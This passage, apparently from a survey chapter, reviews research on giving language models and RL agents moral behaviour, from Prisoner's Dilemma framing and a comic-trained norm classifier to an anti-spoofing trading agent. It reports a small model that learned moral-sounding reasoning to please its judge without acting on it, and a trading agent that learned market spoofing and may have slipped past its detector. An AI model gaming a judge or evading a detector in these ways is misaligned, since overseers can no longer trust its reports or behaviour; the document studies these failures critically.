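The names of the moves strongly affect how language models play, even before any moral training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma for four models. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models always or nearly always cooperated, even after the researchers reframed the task or rescaled the payoffs. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. Researchers who keep the familiar names can therefore mistake a reaction to the words for a moral disposition.

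The same reward can also produce different strategies in different models. A model card from moralgym describes training on the game payoff plus 0.75 times a deontological penalty of 1. Gemma-2-2B learned to cooperate if its partner had just cooperated and defect otherwise, which maximises this reward in a single round. Mistral-7B cooperated at least 94% of the time regardless of what had happened before. In training, 75% of the partner's previous moves were cooperative, so always cooperating would have earned the higher reward most of the time. This is only minor evidence because there was one run per model.

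A harder test is whether training on the game changes a model's moral conduct elsewhere. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three larger models for up to 200 episodes against tit-for-tat. Since even a selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat, Singh included models trained on the game payoff alone. One moral reward added 0.5 times a score for the action, and the other added 0.5 times a score that a second language model gave the model's reasoning.

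Singh then tested the models on 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, and on 30 short scenarios with four possible actions each. The scenario score averages ratings for faults such as harm and deception, so lower is better:

| Training reward | Gemma-2-27B: ETHICS / scenarios | Gemma-2-9B: ETHICS / scenarios | Llama-3.1-8B: ETHICS / scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% / 0.048 | 81.0% / 0.050 | 62.5% / 0.086 |
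| Game payoff | 77.5% / 0.046 | 81.0% / 0.083 | 63.5% / 0.069 |
| Payoff and action score | 66.5% / 0.035 | 83.0% / 0.072 | 63.0% / 0.065 |
| Payoff and reasoning score | 66.5% / 0.032 | 83.5% / 0.067 | 62.5% / 0.072 |

The largest model behaved slightly better in the scenarios after moral training but got 23 more of the 200 questions wrong. The game itself wasn't responsible, because training on the payoff alone cost it one question. Singh also ruled out garbled answers, so the model's yes-or-no judgements really had changed. For Gemma-2-9B the pattern reversed. Its accuracy rose a little, and it behaved worse in the scenarios than it had with no training at all. With only 30 scenarios, rated by one research group, the small differences in conduct may be noise, but the table gives no sign of a general moral improvement. (Moral training did make the largest model much better at resisting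 instructions to adopt an immoral persona.)

Rewarding a model's reasoning requires a judge to score it, and the model can learn to produce reasoning that scores well without following the rule. Singh reports that the judge's scores for a model with 2 billion parameters had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the largest model. Scores that vary so little can't favour good moves over bad ones, and Singh concludes that the small model learned to talk morally without acting accordingly.

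*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap without using games. It trained a model by having it argue moral dilemmas taken from literature and judge its own arguments in a tournament. The model then changed its decisions about half as often when the same dilemma appeared in a different form. But its accuracy on unfamiliar moral benchmarks fell, and it became more likely to accept the framing of a question. This suggests that greater consistency alone is not reliable evidence that a model has learned a rule.

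The most encouraging evidence comes from repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on numerical games containing no moral language, and reported up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. A habit of choosing a particular word could hardly explain that improvement. It appeared only after training on the public goods games, and only if they were about as complex as the model could handle. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, the family that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, didn't produce it.

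Models without such training also behave differently in the two kinds of game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every model it tested cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game. One explanation it considers is that players can contribute partially in a public goods game, but must either cooperate fully or not at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

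## A norm classifier from a children's comic and three ways to use it

Tennant and colleagues could turn moral theories into formulas because every outcome in their games had a payoff for each player. Helping a customer in a post office has no such payoff. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained a language model to score behaviour from written descriptions. Two years later, Al Nahian and colleagues used that model to guide reinforcement learning agents and tried three formulas for combining its scores with the task objective. Two of the formulas cannot reward help that earns no task reward, and the third can promote bad behaviour when its values are negative.

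### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip that has taught manners to readers of the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1946. Goofus does the wrong thing and Gallant does the right thing, so every caption is already labeled as right or wrong behavior. Frazier and colleagues collected 1,387 captions from 1995 to 2017 and used them to fine-tune BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text.

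For each description, the classifier outputs two logits, L_norm for "normative" and L_non for "non-normative". Softmax turns them into probabilities that depend only on the difference between them, which we can call the verdict:

verdict = L_norm − L_non

A verdict of 1.5 means the classifier gives the behaviour an 82% chance of being normative. A verdict of 0 means 50%, and −1.5 means 18%.

Al Nahian and colleagues report that the classifier labelled up to 90% of the captions correctly. Some captions are hard to classify. In one, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera and apologises, so the caption describes both bad and good behaviour.

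Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), who quote that caption in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, got 94.05% accuracy from BERT on the same kind of data. A sentiment model, which detects whether a text sounds positive or negative, scored only 62.46%, so BERT had evidently learned to recognise more than a cheerful tone. But when they used only the 819 captions that came with usable pictures, BERT's accuracy was 72.90%. Training on 655 captions instead of 832 hardly explains a gap of 21 points.

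An agent needs a classifier that also works outside the comic. Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on two unrelated kinds of text with little or no additional training. Al Nahian and colleagues report its accuracy on those texts as 83% and 85%, and they used the classifier in their own experiments with no training beyond the comic.

The main attraction of such a judge is that nobody has to demonstrate the agent's task. Wu and Lin's method needs records of what people did in each state, and collecting demonstrations is expensive. Demonstrations may also fail to convey how important it is *not* to do something. Researchers can train a classifier once, before anyone has chosen a task, and the task's designer can then write a reward for the task alone. A model used in this way is a *normative prior*. A designer can replace it with one trained on another society's stories, since this one reflects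 the Western manners of its time. (Flipping the sign of its verdicts is just as easy, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn that this would produce a deliberately badly behaved agent.)

They used the classifier in three small text-based worlds, where crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. These are some of its average scores, normalised so that they are not the raw logits:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
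|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Aid a customer or coworker | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Stamp a form | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Beat an informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier sensibly scores helping teammates highest and gives beating an informant a negative score. But it scores annoying teammates above aiding a customer, and it gives walking south the lowest score in all three worlds. The scores also differ little, so an agent that uses them gets a weak signal with some serious mistakes.

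### Multiplying two policies

Policy shaping began as a way to teach a task and had nothing to do with ethics. Griffith and colleagues turned a trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels into a feedback policy π_F, using the formula that Wu and Lin later borrowed, and multiplied it by the policy π_R that the agent had learned from its rewards:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the clerk's own policy is to help 27% of the time and stamp 73% of the time, while the feedback policy is to help 80% of the time and stamp 20%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.216 for helping and 0.146 for stamping. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the clerk helps about 60% of the time. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) explains that the feedback judges the action itself, not the state it leads to.

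Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by how much it improved on the same agent without feedback, with 1 as the largest possible improvement. With a perfect trainer who labelled every move, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11. With a trainer who labelled half the moves and got a fifth of the labels wrong, policy shaping scored 0.13 in Pac-Man and 0.22 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.17 and 0.05. The Pac-Man difference with this second trainer is well within the margin of error.

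One problem with reward shaping was that rewards above 1 per label could trap the Frogger agent in endless loops, much like the cyclist, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep them small. When they enlarged Frogger without retuning anything, policy shaping still sped up learning, while reward shaping made almost no difference.

These results don't carry over directly to norms. Griffith and colleagues' trainer labels the best action *for the task*, so the feedback and the rewards eventually favour the same action. A norm can conflict with the task permanently, and then the more confident source prevails, even if the other is more important. Suppose the clerk is 99.9% sure that it should stamp, and a trainer who is right 95% of the time wants it to help. Two labels in favour of helping give odds of 361 to 1, and the clerk still stamps 73% of the time. A third label raises the odds to 6,859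 to 1, and the clerk helps 87% of the time.

### Switching between two policies

A designer can also keep the two policies separate and choose between them at each step. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* and published a short version as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). Their Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a scared ghost, but it learns from demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts.

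The first policy learned from the game's own points and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games, out of a possible 2,170. The second, rule-abiding policy learned from a reward inferred from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations came from another trained agent, which received a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The rule-abiding policy averaged 1,269 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

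An *orchestrator* then chooses between the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, a simple learning algorithm that looks at the situation, picks one of a few options and learns which of them pays best. Here it sees only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Its reward is

λ × (value under the inferred reward) + (1 − λ) × (value under the game's points)

where each value includes what the agent can expect later. The designer chooses λ. At 0 the orchestrator always uses the points-seeking policy, and at 1 it always uses the rule-abiding one.

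Noothigattu and colleagues expected a gradual trade-off between these extremes, but the agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. This method still uses a weighted sum, though in a different place, so the agent's behaviour still switches suddenly. A rough calculation puts the switch at a similar value. After rescaling, the inferred reward for eating a ghost is about −930, which cancels the 200 points when λ is 0.18.

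With moderate values of λ above the switch, the orchestrator used the rule-abiding policy whenever a ghost was scared and the points-seeking policy the rest of the time. This makes sense, because Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is scared. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this method because the designer can easily see which policy is in use at any moment. They describe two alternatives, combining the rewards or combining the demonstrations, but test neither.

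The game leaves little room for the orchestrator to show a benefit. The highest possible score without eating ghosts is 1,370, and the rule-abiding policy already comes within about 100 points of that. This policy's inferred reward also covers eating dots and winning, so it is really a policy for playing the whole game without eating ghosts. A policy rewarded only for following the norm could do so by standing still. For this reason "ethical" is not an accurate name for the rule-abiding policy, though *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that one might be tempted to call it that.

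### Three formulas for one classifier

Al Nahian and colleagues built their agents on an actor-critic design. Each time an agent acts, the classifier takes a description of the action and returns its two logits, which the first two agents use to change the reward.

**GG-pos** multiplies the task reward by the normative logit:

reward = task reward × L_norm

**GG-mix** multiplies it by the verdict:

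reward = task reward × (L_norm − L_non)

**GG-shaped** leaves the reward alone. Before each choice, it runs the classifier on every available action and multiplies the actor's logit for that action by the verdict:

new logit = policy logit × (L_norm − L_non)

The agent then samples its action as usual. (A fourth version, which added the classifier's judgement to the training loss, generally struggled to converge.)

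The clerk shows how much the formulas differ. The classifier logits here are invented, but they reflect a judge that approves of helping and is nearly neutral about stamping:

| | Help a customer | Stamp a form |
|---|---|---|
| L_norm | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| L_non | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Verdict | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 |
| Reward under GG-pos | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward under GG-mix | 0 | 0.2 |
| Policy logit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
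| Chance of the action | 27% | 73% |
| New logit under GG-shaped | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Chance under GG-shaped | 61% | 39% |

Helping earns 0 under both reward formulas because they multiply by a task reward of zero, so the clerk's best policy is still to stamp all day. GG-shaped more than doubles the chance of helping, because the actor assigns helping a logit even without a task reward. Likewise, in the experiments, GG-shaped was the only one of the three that regularly helped people in the post office.

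The reward formulas can still work when both the normative and non-normative actions earn task reward. For example, a superhero who needs information can ask an informant or beat him. If getting the information earns a task reward of 1 and the verdicts are 1.5 for asking and −1 for beating, GG-mix gives rewards of 1.5 and −1. Asking remains the better choice even if it takes a few more steps.

Al Nahian and colleagues introduce policy shaping as an alternative to summing the two rewards, which they consider hard to tune. But GG-pos and GG-mix are products, so the comparison does not include a sum. With a weight w on the verdict, a sum would give a reward of 1.5w for helping and 1 + 0.2w for stamping, so helping would have the higher reward once w exceeded 0.77. The failure of the products therefore does not show whether an ordinary bonus for normative actions would have worked.

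### What multiplication does to the signs

The rest of this analysis follows from the formulas, but Al Nahian and colleagues do not carry it out, though they do mention that a negative verdict under GG-mix can turn a reward into a penalty.

A negative verdict also turns a penalty into a reward. Suppose the clerk loses 10 for damaging a parcel. If it damages one by throwing it at a customer, and the verdict is −1.5, GG-mix gives it a reward of −10 × −1.5 = 15. Even a small penalty for each step, as in Pac-Man, would have this effect. With a step penalty of 1, insulting a customer at a verdict of −1.5 would give the clerk a reward of 1.5, while helping at a verdict of 1.5 would give it a penalty of 1.5. Al Nahian and colleagues list only positive task rewards for their worlds, so they may never have encountered the problem, but many other tasks include penalties.

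Another weakness of GG-pos is that it depends on the overall level of the classifier's logits, while training fixes only the difference between them. Logits of 1 and −0.5 express the same confidence as logits of −1 and −2.5, yet GG-pos turns a reward of 1 into 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

GG-shaped multiplies a policy logit, which can also be negative. Suppose the clerk can kick the counter as well, and the actor's logits are 0.5 for helping, 1.5 for stamping and −2 for kicking. The clerk then kicks the counter 2% of the time. If the classifier's verdict on kicking is −1.5, meaning disapproval, the two negative numbers multiply to give a new logit of 3, and the clerk kicks the counter 85% of the time.

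Approval can backfire too. Adding the same number to every policy logit does not change the agent's policy, but it does change what GG-shaped makes of it. All three rows below start from the same policy and use the same verdicts of 1.5 and 0.2. The last column adds the verdict to the logit instead of multiplying:

| Policy logits (help, stamp) | Chance of helping | After multiplying | After adding |
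|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 27% | 99.999% | 57% |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 27% | 61% | 57% |
| −1.5, −0.5 | 27% | 10% | 57% |

In the last row, the classifier rates helping very highly, but the clerk helps less than before. The designer cannot tell from the clerk's behavior which row applies.

Adding the logits avoids this and is equivalent to Griffith and colleagues' method. Multiplying two probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so multiplying two policies means adding their logits. GG-shaped multiplies the logits instead of the probabilities, which makes it a different method from the original.

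The difference also affects how a designer can adjust the agent. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest scaling the classifier's output to make normative behaviour more or less frequent. Under addition, scaling it down to 0 would restore the agent's original policy. Under GG-shaped, it would make every new logit 0, so the agent would pick its actions at random. The same happens if the classifier gives every action a 50% chance of being normative. A verdict of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the action is normative, leaves a logit unchanged. Scaling all the verdicts up makes the agent choose the action with the highest new logit more consistently, but never changes which action that is.

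### Whether training can undo the shaping

GG-shaped adds no reward when the clerk helps, so the rewards keep favouring stamping throughout training. Policy shaping still works on a Q-learning agent. The agent's Q-values predict future reward, so they stay at 10 for stamping and 9 for helping, and a bonus added when the agent chooses an action keeps its full effect. A penalty subtracted from a Q-value at that point lasts for the same reason.

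An actor's logits don't predict anything, so training can move them without limit. Under verdicts of 1.5 and 0.2, the actor would return to helping only 27% of the time if its logit for helping stayed at 0.5 and its logit for stamping rose from 1.5 to 8.75. Multiplying these logits by the verdicts gives 0.75 and 1.75, which produce the original split. Further increases in the stamping logit would nearly eliminate helping.

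The course of training depends on which policy it updates, and Al Nahian and colleagues do not specify this. If the update takes the multiplication into account, the learning algorithm can correct for any verdict other than exactly 0. It can even correct for a negative verdict, by lowering the actor's logit to make the action more likely. The sign faults would then mostly disturb early training, and given enough time, both they and the effect of the shaping would disappear.

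The alternative is to sample actions from the shaped policy but update the actor as if it had chosen them. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that policy gradient methods, which include actor-critic agents, require the actions to come from the policy that is learning. Breaking this requirement does not protect the norm either. In the clerk's case, with both verdicts positive, each update still raises the logit for stamping and lowers the one for helping, so the clerk still drifts back to stamping. With verdicts of 1.5 for helping and −2 for stamping, the same updates make the clerk stamp less and less. The clerk then follows the norm, but only because the learning algorithm is pushing in the wrong direction, and it would keep doing so even if the classifier had misjudged stamping.

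Training can stop before any of this happens. The GG-shaped agent was still helping people after 1,000 episodes in the post office, but its learning rate was very low (0.00003), so it may have only partly returned to its task. The agent also never sees which of the three descriptions the classifier was given, so the actor cannot exactly cancel a classifier output that changes from one step to the next.

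*The Actor-Advisor* proposes a way for outside advice to influence an actor-critic agent's choices without preventing it from converging. The agent can still learn to break a norm, though, if doing so earns more reward. The actor can use larger logits to offset any advice probability above 0, but not a probability of 0, because multiplying the two policies keeps that action at 0. A designer can therefore ban an action permanently by multiplying the policies and setting the action's advice probability to 0. GG-shaped cannot do this, because a verdict of 0 gives the action a logit of 0, and softmax still gives that action some chance.

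## How the three agents behaved in three text worlds

If the formulas are right, GG-pos and GG-mix should follow a norm only when the polite action also earns task reward, while GG-shaped can promote helpful actions that earn no task reward. Al Nahian and colleagues tested these agents and a baseline trained only on task reward in three small worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good conduct.

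### Three kinds of conflict

The worlds run on TextWorld, a framework for games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The agents recognise a situation from the name of the room and the objects in it, and choose from a list of available commands, so they don't have to learn to read the descriptions.

In *Playground World*, the agent is a child getting ready for a team game. It has to collect its gear, put it on, join a team meeting and go out to the playground. The meeting earns a large reward and the other steps earn small ones. The agent can also help or annoy its teammates, but neither affects the task reward.

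In *Superhero World*, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can get the information by beating an informant or by doing him a favour and asking, and it can stop the robbery by shooting the robbers or persuading them to surrender. The violent route is shorter and earns the same task reward as the peaceful one, so an agent that favours shorter routes should choose it.

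In *Clerk World*, helping others reduces the reward the agent can earn. The agent works in a post office with ten scattered forms, and none of its possible actions is obviously rude. It earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing the job. Each time it uses the "aid" or "ask" command on a customer or coworker, one randomly chosen form stops giving a reward, which represents the time that helping would take.

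The classifier takes sentences as input, so each action needed a description. To avoid biasing the results with their own wording, Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 crowd workers, told them the setting and the character's role, and asked how such a person would perform the action. In the survey's example, a shopper's "eat carrot" becomes "He ate the carrot but it was gross." Each action had three descriptions, and the program picked one at random at every step.

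Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times per world, for 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. They measured conduct by

n_norm / (n_norm + n_task)

where n_norm is the number of normative actions the agent took and n_task is the number of task actions. Task actions are those on the shortest way to finish the job, which in Clerk World means moving, taking and stamping. In Superhero World the shortest way is the violent one, so there they compared normative with non-normative actions instead. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, and the agents never saw them.

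### Results

All four agents earned the maximum task reward in Playground World. The baseline learned to skip the optional actions, while GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time.

The result for GG-pos is odd because, like the baseline, it earns no reward for helping a teammate. Its formula does change the size of the task rewards, and smaller rewards may have given it less incentive to avoid wasting steps. If so, some of that 40% consists of wasted steps.

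In Superhero World, all four agents again earned the maximum. The baseline preferred the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix took almost only normative actions. This fits the formulas because agents earn task reward on either route.

GG-shaped chose normative actions more than half the time, but not consistently. Al Nahian and colleagues found that the classifier misjudged some descriptions of normative actions, so the same action could move up or down the ranking depending on which description the program picked. The same errors affected the other two agents only through their rewards, which training averages over many episodes. If the classifier scores an action's three descriptions 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, a GG-mix agent learns from an average of 0.83 and still favours the action. GG-shaped applies each score immediately, so a third of the time it reverses the sign of the action's logit.

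The agents differed most clearly in Clerk World. The baseline earned the most task reward, and GG-pos and GG-mix almost never helped anyone. GG-shaped took two to six times as many normative actions as the others, but the others took so few that its total may still have been small. It earned about 40% of the best task score.

GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the task reward by the normative reward, so helping people, which has a task reward of 0, earns nothing however large the normative reward is. Al Nahian and colleagues instead suggest that the two agents ignored people because the normative reward "added" to the task reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. If that were right, a designer could fix the problem by scaling up the classifier's output. Under multiplication, however, doubling that output doubles the reward for stamping and leaves the reward for helping at 0.

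### The classifier's verdicts

The agents could only be as considerate as their judge. Al Nahian and colleagues list its average scores for 36 actions. The table below pairs some of them, again as the normative score minus the non-normative score:

| Considerate action | Score | Less considerate action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.163 | Annoy teammates | 0.127 |
| Pay attention | 0.123 | Interrupt the team | 0.073 |
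| Ask the informant | 0.039 | Beat the informant | −0.024 |
| Share ideas | 0.107 | Make fun of others | 0.122 |
| Join the meeting | 0.090 | Avoid the meeting | 0.148 |
| Prompt a surrender | 0.015 | Shoot the robbers | 0.035 |

The classifier ranks three of these six pairs in the wrong order. On average, it rates making fun of others and annoying teammates as more normative than not. It gives its highest score, 0.167, to taking off one's sports gear.

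Only five of the 36 actions have a negative average. One is beating the informant, and the other four are going north, south, east and west. Al Nahian and colleagues observe that the crowd workers sometimes added charged words when describing neutral actions such as going, waiting and looking. Those words can be enough to sway the classifier, which was trained on a comic about manners.

In Clerk World, the low scores for walking don't affect GG-pos or GG-mix, because walking earns no task reward. GG-shaped applies the verdict to every choice, including where to walk, and the agent has to walk to find the forms. If the actor's logit for walking is positive, a negative verdict makes it negative, and the agent walks less. The agent may therefore have lost some of the 60% of its task score because it had trouble leaving the room.

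One observation fits this suspicion. Al Nahian and colleagues note that task reward in Clerk World fell later in training without a matching increase in normative actions, so extra helping did not cause the fall. (They report the score relative to the best score at the same stage of training, so it could also fall because another agent improved.)

The scores also don't fully explain GG-mix's behavior in Superhero World. Beating the informant has a negative average score, which turns its reward into a penalty, so GG-mix learned to ask him instead. But the classifier scores shooting the robbers higher than prompting a surrender, and GG-mix still behaved almost entirely normatively. It may have done so because calling the police scores 0.109.

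Al Nahian and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by training GG-mix on one set of descriptions at a time, instead of picking among the three at random. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred normative actions. The third produced an agent that mixed normative and non-normative actions, because the classifier labeled some descriptions in that set the opposite way from the researchers. The world, rewards and available actions were the same each time, so rephrasing the descriptions was enough to change whether the superhero behaved well.

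They conclude that their labels generally agree with the crowd workers, but they didn't quite test this, because the workers described the actions without judging them. The agreement was between the labels and the classifier, on two of the three sets of sentences.

### Would a random agent score higher?

The definition of normative actions behind this measure is too broad if read literally. Al Nahian and colleagues include every available action outside the task set, except those that make the main quest fail, so annoying a teammate counts as normative, as do looking around and doing nothing. Elsewhere they say they labelled only a subset of the actions, so they may have left out the rude ones.

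Suppose a locker room offers four actions, which are collecting gear, helping a teammate, annoying a teammate and looking around. The table shows how four imaginary agents would score over 20 actions. The last column uses a stricter measure, in which only helping counts as normative and the calculation ignores annoying and looking:

| Agent | Collects gear | Helps | Annoys | Looks | Ratio, literal definition | Ratio, only helping counts |
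|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-minded | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Considerate | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Rude | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 50% |

The random agent gets the best score on both measures. Stricter labels would identify the rude agent, but a random agent could still outscore a considerate one.

GG-shaped can make an agent more random, because a verdict between 0 and 1 moves a logit towards 0. Suppose the clerk's logits are 3 for stamping and 0 for helping, so that it helps 5% of the time. If the classifier gives both actions a verdict of 0.3, the new logits are 0.9 and 0, and the clerk helps 29% of the time even though helping got no higher a verdict than stamping.

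The real verdicts may well have been this small. Al Nahian and colleagues list normalised scores instead of logits, but if an action's two scores share a scale, the logarithm of their ratio gives the verdict. The largest average verdict would then be ln(0.354 / 0.187), or about 0.64. Further training could restore the actor's preferences by enlarging its logits, but Clerk World had the fewest episodes of the three.

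Al Nahian and colleagues' comparison with the baseline shows that GG-shaped changed the agent's behaviour, but it can't show that the norms in the comic caused the change. Shuffling the classifier's outputs at random among the actions and training GG-shaped again would settle the question, but they did not run this control. If the shuffled version "helped" as often and lost as much task reward, the norms the classifier had learned would have contributed nothing.

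The results for GG-pos and GG-mix in Superhero World are much harder to explain by random action. The measure there compares two deliberate routes, and an agent acting at random would not choose normative actions almost every time, as these two did. GG-shaped's score of somewhat more than half is weaker evidence of a preference for normative actions. The peaceful route takes more actions than the violent one, so an agent with no preference between them could also score above half.

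All three worlds are also tiny. Playground World, for example, has three rooms. The same researchers designed the conflicts and labelled the actions. This is reasonable for a first test of three formulas, but it doesn't show how the agents would handle situations the researchers hadn't designed.

### Adding the reward instead

In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for acting like the characters in a short story, and added this reward to the game's own score. The 2021 study had left this kind of sum out of its comparison. Mark Riedl co-authored both studies.

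In the game *9:05*, the player wakes up and has to get to work. An agent trained on the game's score alone simply leaves the house. Peng and colleagues gave another agent a one-sentence story in which someone eats a Pop-Tart and takes a shower before work. Software breaks such a story into facts of the form (you, drink, coffee). As the agent plays, a second program builds a similar list of facts about the game, and the agent earns a bonus whenever a new fact matches one from the story:

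reward = game score + α × (story bonus) + β × (exploration bonus)

Only new facts count toward the bonus, so the agent can't keep collecting it by repeating one action. Because the bonus is a separate term, the agent can earn reward for breakfast even in a game that gives none for it.

Each agent played 20 test games. The numbers before the slash are for the agent with a story, and those after it are for the same agent without one:

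| Game | Games won | Average steps | Story bonus (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 100% / 100% | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 (4) |
| Shopping | 100% / 100% | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 (4) |
| See Doctor | 95% / 95% | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 (8) |

The agents with a story took longer and won just as often. The last column measures the reward on which they trained, so it is less informative than it looks. Peng and colleagues therefore asked 30 people to compare transcripts. In 9:05, 64% thought the agent with a story showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, and 9% thought the other agent did. In Shopping the figures were 67% and 8%. In See Doctor they were 54% and 23%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

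These games resemble Playground World in that the extra actions only take time. An agent that gave up reward to help somebody would be stronger evidence. The method also needs a story about each task, whereas the comic-strip classifier needed nothing new for each one. Peng and colleagues showed that stories written by ChatGPT can be used, even when they mention objects that aren't in the game.

Stories can also teach agents bad conduct. In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues trained agents on stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum, then asked people which of two agents had a given persona. People recognised the thug most easily, answering correctly 73% of the time.

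### A trader trained not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) applied Al Nahian and colleagues' idea of re-ranking actions to a stock-trading agent. *Spoofing*, which US law forbids, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. For example, a trader who owns shares can place many fake offers to buy, wait for others to raise the price in response to the apparent demand, then sell the shares and cancel the offers.

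Each action in a spoofing sequence is innocent by itself, so scoring actions one at a time would miss the spoofing. Byrd instead trained a neural network on sequences of 20 actions from a simulated market, some of them produced by a hand-written spoofing program. The network outputs a number Θ between 0 and 1, with higher values for sequences that look more like spoofing. On roughly half a million test sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

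Byrd then gave a Q-learning agent the ability to place and cancel orders and rewarded it for profit. Nobody told it about spoofing, but it learned to spoof anyway. Two further agents used the detector to avoid this:

- **Reward scaling** multiplies the reward for closing a profitable position by (1 − Θ).
- **Action re-ranking** tentatively adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, runs the detector on the result, and multiplies that action's Q-value by (1 − Θ) before the softmax.

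The table gives the mean results. The last column shows the profit of the ten traders who predict prices from other people's orders, and who are therefore the natural victims of spoofing:

| Trading agent | Average Θ | Its profit ($) | Order-book traders' profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written, spoofing | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learns, cannot cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
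| Learns, unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learns, reward scaling | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learns, action re-ranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Multiplication works better here than in Clerk World because Byrd's agent earns its reward from the behaviour it has to stop. The clerk had to start doing something unprofitable. The multiplier also never falls below 0, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

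Re-ranking can still make the action it is meant to discourage more likely when Q-values are negative, much as GG-shaped does with negative logits. Suppose a spoofing action has a Q-value of −2 and an honest one −1, so the agent spoofs 27% of the time. If Θ is 0.9 for the spoofing action and 0 for the honest one, the new values are −0.2 and −1, and the agent spoofs 69% of the time. Byrd's agent pays a small cost for every order, so negative Q-values are possible, though the results suggest they did little harm.

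Byrd concludes that both agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The last two columns cast some doubt on this. The agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much as they did against the honest program. The agents may have found a legal strategy that hurts the same traders, spoofed rarely but very profitably, or found a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise.

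The detector can't distinguish between these possibilities, because Byrd used it both to train the agents and to grade them. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score, and that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. Byrd proposes using several detectors at once. Instead of a single detector, Alcaraz uses a system in which stakeholders' arguments determine which norms apply, and the outcome becomes a reward.

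Of Byrd's two agents, the re-ranking agent did slightly better on both profit and detector score. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, found a wider gap in 25 much larger text games. Policy shaping caused less harm and made more task progress than reward shaping, although their reward shaping subtracted a penalty instead of multiplying.

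## Jiminy Cricket and the choice between reward and policy

The games in that comparison come from the Jiminy Cricket suite. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built it in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* and used it to test the same moral classifier in an agent's reward and in its choice of action. Applying the classifier to the choice of action worked better, but the result is less informative than it looks because the two penalties differed greatly in strength.

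### Moral labels in the source code

The Jiminy Cricket suite consists of 25 text adventures from Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The player reads a description, types a command such as "open window" and earns points for solving puzzles. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, while Al Nahian and colleagues' three worlds had 12 locations in total.

A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Each label has three parts, which are a valence (good or bad), a target (the agent or others) and a degree from 1 to 3. These are some of the team's examples:

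| Degree | Bad for others | Bad for the agent | Good for others |
|---|---|---|---|
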